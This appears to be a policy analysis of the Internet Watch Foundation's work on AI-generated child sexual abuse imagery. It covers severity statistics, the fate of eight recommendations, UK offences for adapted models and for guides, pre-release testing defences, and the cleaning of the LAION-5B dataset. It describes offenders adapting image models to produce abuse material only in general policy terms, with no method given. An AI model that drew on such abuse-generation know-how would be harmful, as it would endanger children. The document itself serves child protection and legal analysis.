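The October report found that the severity of AI imagery matched that of other CSAM, but this did not last. On the same forum, the share of AI imagery in Category A rose by ten percentage points in about six months. The IWF thought the tools and their users had become better at complex scenes.

Among the hotline's still images in 2025, AI images differed moderately in severity from other CSAM. According to the IWF, 23 per cent of AI images were in Category A, the most severe, compared with 15 per cent of other images. But 64 per cent were in Category C, the least severe, compared with 50 per cent of other images, so describing AI images simply as more extreme would be incomplete. A much smaller share of AI images than of other images was in Category B.

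The gap is much wider for video. In 2025, analysts put 65 per cent of AI videos in Category A, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos. The AI share may have fallen during the year. The Japan Times gave 78 per cent for the first six months, which implies about 57 per cent for the second six if the two counts are consistent. The 2023 finding fairly described one forum in one month, but it is no longer safe to cite as a general fact about AI CSAM.

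The other statement was a forecast that realistic full-motion video would become commonplace "at some point". The IWF invited readers to imagine the technology in one year or in five but gave no date, so the forecast could hardly have been proved wrong quickly. Its direction was right, however. In the spring of 2024 analysts found nine AI videos on the forum, all of them edits of existing footage, and the few fully synthetic videos they had seen elsewhere were crude. Two years later the IWF said that realistic AI video was "now commonplace".

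The IWF was assessing its own prediction, and "commonplace" is imprecise. The 3,443 AI videos made up about 5 per cent of the 63,682 criminal videos it confirmed in 2025, while AI images made up 1 per cent of criminal images. Realistic AI video had become a regular part of the hotline's work within about two years of the forecast, although most of the criminal video analysts identified still showed real children.

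## The eight recommendations and what was done about each

Only the least demanding of the IWF's eight recommendations, that AI companies ban the generation of CSAM in their terms of service, has clearly been carried out. Four have been partly carried out, and published evidence doesn't establish whether the other three have been.

In July 2024 the IWF published a progress table alongside its second forum study, with entries for every recommendation except the eighth. The biggest change since then is the Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026.

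| No. | Addressed to | What the IWF asked for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government | Raise AI CSAM at the AI Safety Summit and seek international agreement on it | Partly done, October 2023 |
| 2 | Government | Review the law, and make guides to generating AI CSAM illegal | Partly done: new law passed April 2026, not in force in late August |
| 3 | Government | Consider letting the IWF examine training datasets | Unknown: talks under way in July 2024 |
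| 4 | Police | Cover AI CSAM in College of Policing training and give graders clear guidance | Partly done by July 2024, unknown since |
| 5 | Regulators | Ensure oversight of AI models before release | Partly done: the April 2026 Act allows for testing but does not require it |
| 6 | Technology companies | Ban the generation of CSAM in terms and conditions | Done by the main companies by July 2024 |
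| 7 | Search services | Stop listing links to models known to produce AI CSAM | Unknown: promises in April 2024, no reported removals |
| 8 | Technology companies | Consider the problems AI CSAM creates for content moderation | Unknown: no progress reported in July 2024 |

### A pledge made beside the summit

The IWF wanted ministers to discuss AI CSAM at the AI Safety Summit and to get other governments to commit to working together on it. The result was a fringe event on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, which the IWF hosted with the Home Office at Chatham House. According to the IWF's progress table, 33 governments, technology companies, charities, police bodies and academics agreed a non-binding pledge to tackle AI CSAM.

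In the table, the IWF wrote that the signatories agreed the pledge "at the summit", which readers could take to mean Bletchley Park. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed there, does not mention child sexual abuse. Its specific concerns include cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, in keeping with the focus on frontier AI that ministers had announced beforehand. The pledge on AI CSAM came from a separate event, so it is a mistake to write that the summit adopted it.

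International agreement matters to the IWF because nearly everything it finds is hosted outside the UK. Its 2024 table lists two signs of progress, a G7 communiqué on AI and planned changes to the EU directive on child sexual abuse that would require member states to criminalise AI CSAM. The EU also passed its AI Act in 2024, but that law regulates AI systems and doesn't create this requirement. At the end of September 2026 the IWF was still urging the EU to act, so it evidently did not regard the European part of this recommendation as complete.

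### The exemption for guides

The IWF asked the Ministry of Justice to commission a review of the laws on removing AI CSAM, and wanted the review to cover making it illegal to exchange guides to generating it. The IWF's 2024 table lists several attempts to amend the law, but no review.

The IWF had found a narrow gap in section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, which makes it an offence to possess a "paedophile manual", meaning any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. The definition of abuse covers offences involving indecent photographs, "but not pseudo-photographs". A person could therefore possess a guide to generating realistic AI images without breaking section 69, even though generating the images was a crime. The IWF saw an argument for treating the gap as "low priority but easy to solve", by adding pseudo-photographs to the definition.

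Changing the law took two and a half years. In 2024 supporters proposed three amendments to the Criminal Justice Bill, including one to extend the manual offence and one on chatbots that simulate sexual activity with a child. An amendment to a separate data protection bill would have made it an offence to train an AI tool on CSAM. None of these became law. The IWF said the Criminal Justice Bill amendments had wide support in Parliament and were lost because of the timing of the general election. Labour's front bench had spoken in favour of changing the law, and the Conservatives had said they intended to bring amendments back.

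The new Labour government's Crime and Policing Act 2026 received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Section 75 removes the exemption for pseudo-photographs in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It also covers guidance on creating prohibited images, which can include cartoons and drawings. Section 76 creates a similar offence for Scotland, with a maximum sentence of three years.

### An offence the 2023 report did not ask for

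The same Act creates an offence covering AI models adapted to produce CSAM. In October 2023 the IWF had reached no conclusion on whether such an offence was desirable or even possible. Possessing an adapted model might amount only to preparing for a crime, and prosecutors might be unable to prove which images had been used to adapt it. But the IWF found it hard to see any legitimate use for such a model.

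By July 2024 the IWF had added four recommendations to the original eight. One called for an offence of using personal data or digital information to create models or files that facilitate AI CSAM. The 2026 offence is therefore closer to what the IWF asked for in 2024, and the October 2023 report did not call for it.

Section 72 applies to anything "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images, including a program, a data file or an online service. Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply one carries up to five years in prison. This wording avoids one of the IWF's difficulties, because prosecutors have to show what the model was for rather than which images it was trained on. They may still struggle with a model that has several uses. In its factsheet, also called *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the government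 says the offence will not criminalise AI developers and targets offenders who optimise models to create CSAM.

People have a defence if they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what they had, or if they received a model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences cover crime prevention work, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

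The rules for websites could matter as much as the prison sentence. A site that stores a user's file is exempt if it did not know that the file was an illegal model and removes it promptly once it finds out. In 2023 the IWF was unsure whether anyone had grounds to ask a legitimate model-sharing site to take such a model down. Once the offence is in force, a site within reach of the UK courts would take a legal risk if it ignored a well-founded notice.

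(The government's factsheet implies that the offence covers prohibited images throughout the UK. In the Scottish version, section 74, the definition includes only photographs and pseudo-photographs.)

### What was in force, and what was not

In late August 2026, the official text of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 still listed sections 72 to 76 as not in force. Under the Act, the Home Secretary has to make regulations to bring the model and manual offences into force in England and Wales. Scottish ministers decide when the Scottish versions begin, and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice decides when its own model offence does.

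Some of the Act did take effect on 29 June 2026. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, lists provisions on "purported intimate image generators" among the changes in force. These generators are tools for faking intimate images of people without their consent, and they fall under section 99, a separate offence with a maximum sentence of three years. A report that the UK's ban on "image generators" has begun may therefore refer only to that section.

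By 6 November the official contents page of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 listed a further set of commencement regulations, so it is worth checking whether the model offence is still pending.

### Police training

In September 2023 the College of Policing's course on grading images did not yet cover AI-generated ones. By July 2024 the College had released a separate training product on deepfakes and was consulting the Crown Prosecution Service before issuing more guidance to graders.

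That is progress, but general training on deepfakes may not help graders decide which of the two laws applies to an image, a decision the IWF's analysts found difficult. No later evidence shows whether the extra guidance appeared.

### Testing models before their release

The most ambitious recommendation was for proper regulatory oversight of AI models before companies sell them or release them as open source. The government turned down new legislation of this kind in February 2024, when it replied to the consultation on its AI white paper. It said it would "not rush to legislate" because quick rules would soon be out of date, and that existing regulators could deal with AI risks in their own fields. (The IWF's table dates the white paper to August 2023, but the government first published it in March of that year.)

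Developers also risked committing an offence if they tested whether their model could generate CSAM and it did. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk". They could not find out when their safeguards failed or confirm that a fix had worked.

The government responded with a testing defence in the Act, which lets ministers make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution for specified offences. An earlier version of the clause covered only CSAM, but the final version also covers extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and advice on grooming. The Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, said the change would "ensure AI systems can be made safe at the source", according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex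 abuse imagery with tougher testing*. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) named the IWF as one possible tester.

The defence permits authorised organisations to test models, but does not oblige a developer to have its model tested or to withhold one that fails. MLex's statement that developers would face "new obligations" therefore overstates the change. The BBC reported that some campaigners wanted more, and the NSPCC, a children's charity, called for a mandatory duty on developers.

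The main argument for a duty is that an open-source model can't be held back once it is released, so what it can produce needs to be checked before then. A voluntary scheme is also likely to attract developers who were already careful.

The government's 2024 reasons concerned AI regulation in general and are weaker here. The legal test for pseudo-photographs is long established, so testers would know what to look for, even if rules about what AI can do may well become outdated quickly. Existing regulators could not simply have told companies to run the tests, because the tests might have been illegal.

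A more serious objection is that a test before release cannot show how people will later adapt a model. Offenders do adapt models, and copies already downloaded stay in use. Foreign developers might also ignore a UK rule. Compulsory testing would therefore be most useful for closed models and new open-source ones, and would do little about the adapted models that offenders were sharing on the forums. The new offence targets those adapted models. These limits are a good reason to have both compulsory testing and the offence.

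### Looking inside the datasets

The IWF also asked the government to consider extending its remit so that it could examine the data used to train AI models. In July 2024 the IWF reported only that it was working with departments to see what further support it could give.

By then there was good evidence that training data needed checking. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images that developers had used to train image models. Thiel found 3,226 entries that he suspected linked to CSAM, and outside checks confirmed about 1,000. These were fewer than one in a million entries, but anyone who had downloaded all the images probably possessed illegal ones without knowing it.

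LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, took it offline the same month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, without 2,236 links that matched lists from the IWF and other child protection bodies. The IWF thus helped to clean a major dataset without any announced change to its remit. The cleaning could not affect models already trained on the old list.

The testing defence is not a full substitute for inspecting the training data, because a tester sees what a model produces, which may reveal little about the images it was trained on. The October report cited research in which people recovered near-copies of some training images from large models, but the IWF said it needed further study to know whether this was also possible with smaller, adapted models.

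### What the companies promised

By July 2024, OpenAI, Stability AI and many other companies had banned the use of their technology to create CSAM, according to the IWF's table. The bans give companies that run their own services clear grounds to close accounts, but they do very little about open-source models that people run offline.

Stability AI went further and joined the IWF in June 2024. The IWF's *Highlights of the Year* describes it as the first AI service provider to become a member, with access to the IWF's tools for preventing the spread of abuse imagery. Members pay fees, so the IWF now receives money from the AI industry, which it wants the government to regulate.

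In April 2024 the leading AI developers signed up to voluntary safety principles drawn up by Thorn, an American child protection charity, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network. The IWF's table lists these principles as the response to its recommendation on search services. They are relevant because the signatories, which included Google and Microsoft, committed to removing from their platforms and search results models built to produce AI CSAM. But the IWF did not report that any search service had removed a link. Search companies could show whether they have done so by publishing the number of links they have removed.

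In its recommendation on content moderation, the IWF asked companies "to carefully consider" how moderators should decide what to deal with first and how they should handle AI CSAM mixed in with images of real abuse. It is hard to say what would count as doing this, and nobody outside a company can tell how carefully it has considered either problem.

Regulation may supersede this recommendation. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026), Ofcom has proposed rules that would require platforms to tackle CSAM, including AI-generated material, or face fines of up to 10 per cent of global revenue. But a government press release from the day before, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), refers to "new laws". A writer who cites either should check which rules are in force.

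### Influence and coincidence

The change to the manual offence is the clearest case of the IWF's influence. In October 2023 the IWF identified the relevant section of the 2015 Act and suggested how to amend it. The government's factsheet of May 2026 describes the same gap in the law and cites, in support of the change, two guides that the IWF had found in March and May 2023. The factsheet does not name the October report, so it is safer to credit the IWF's evidence than the report alone.

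For the model offence, the factsheet again relies on the IWF, this time for the web page with links to models of 128 named victims. The IWF reported that page in its July 2024 update, so this supports the view that the IWF influenced the law, but not that its first report did.

(The factsheet is a poor source for the IWF's severity figures. It puts 33 per cent of AI images and 23 per cent of non-AI videos in Category A, while the IWF's own figures for 2025 are 23 and 43 per cent.)

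The other measures are less clearly linked to the report. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the IWF recorded its first AI cases. Thiel's study appeared only eight weeks after the IWF's report, which left little time for the report to have prompted it. The Thorn principles came six months after the report and overlap with two of its recommendations, but Thorn had been working on the same problem itself. The Chatham House meeting has a clearer link, since the IWF co-hosted it and used it to draw attention to the findings it had published five days earlier.
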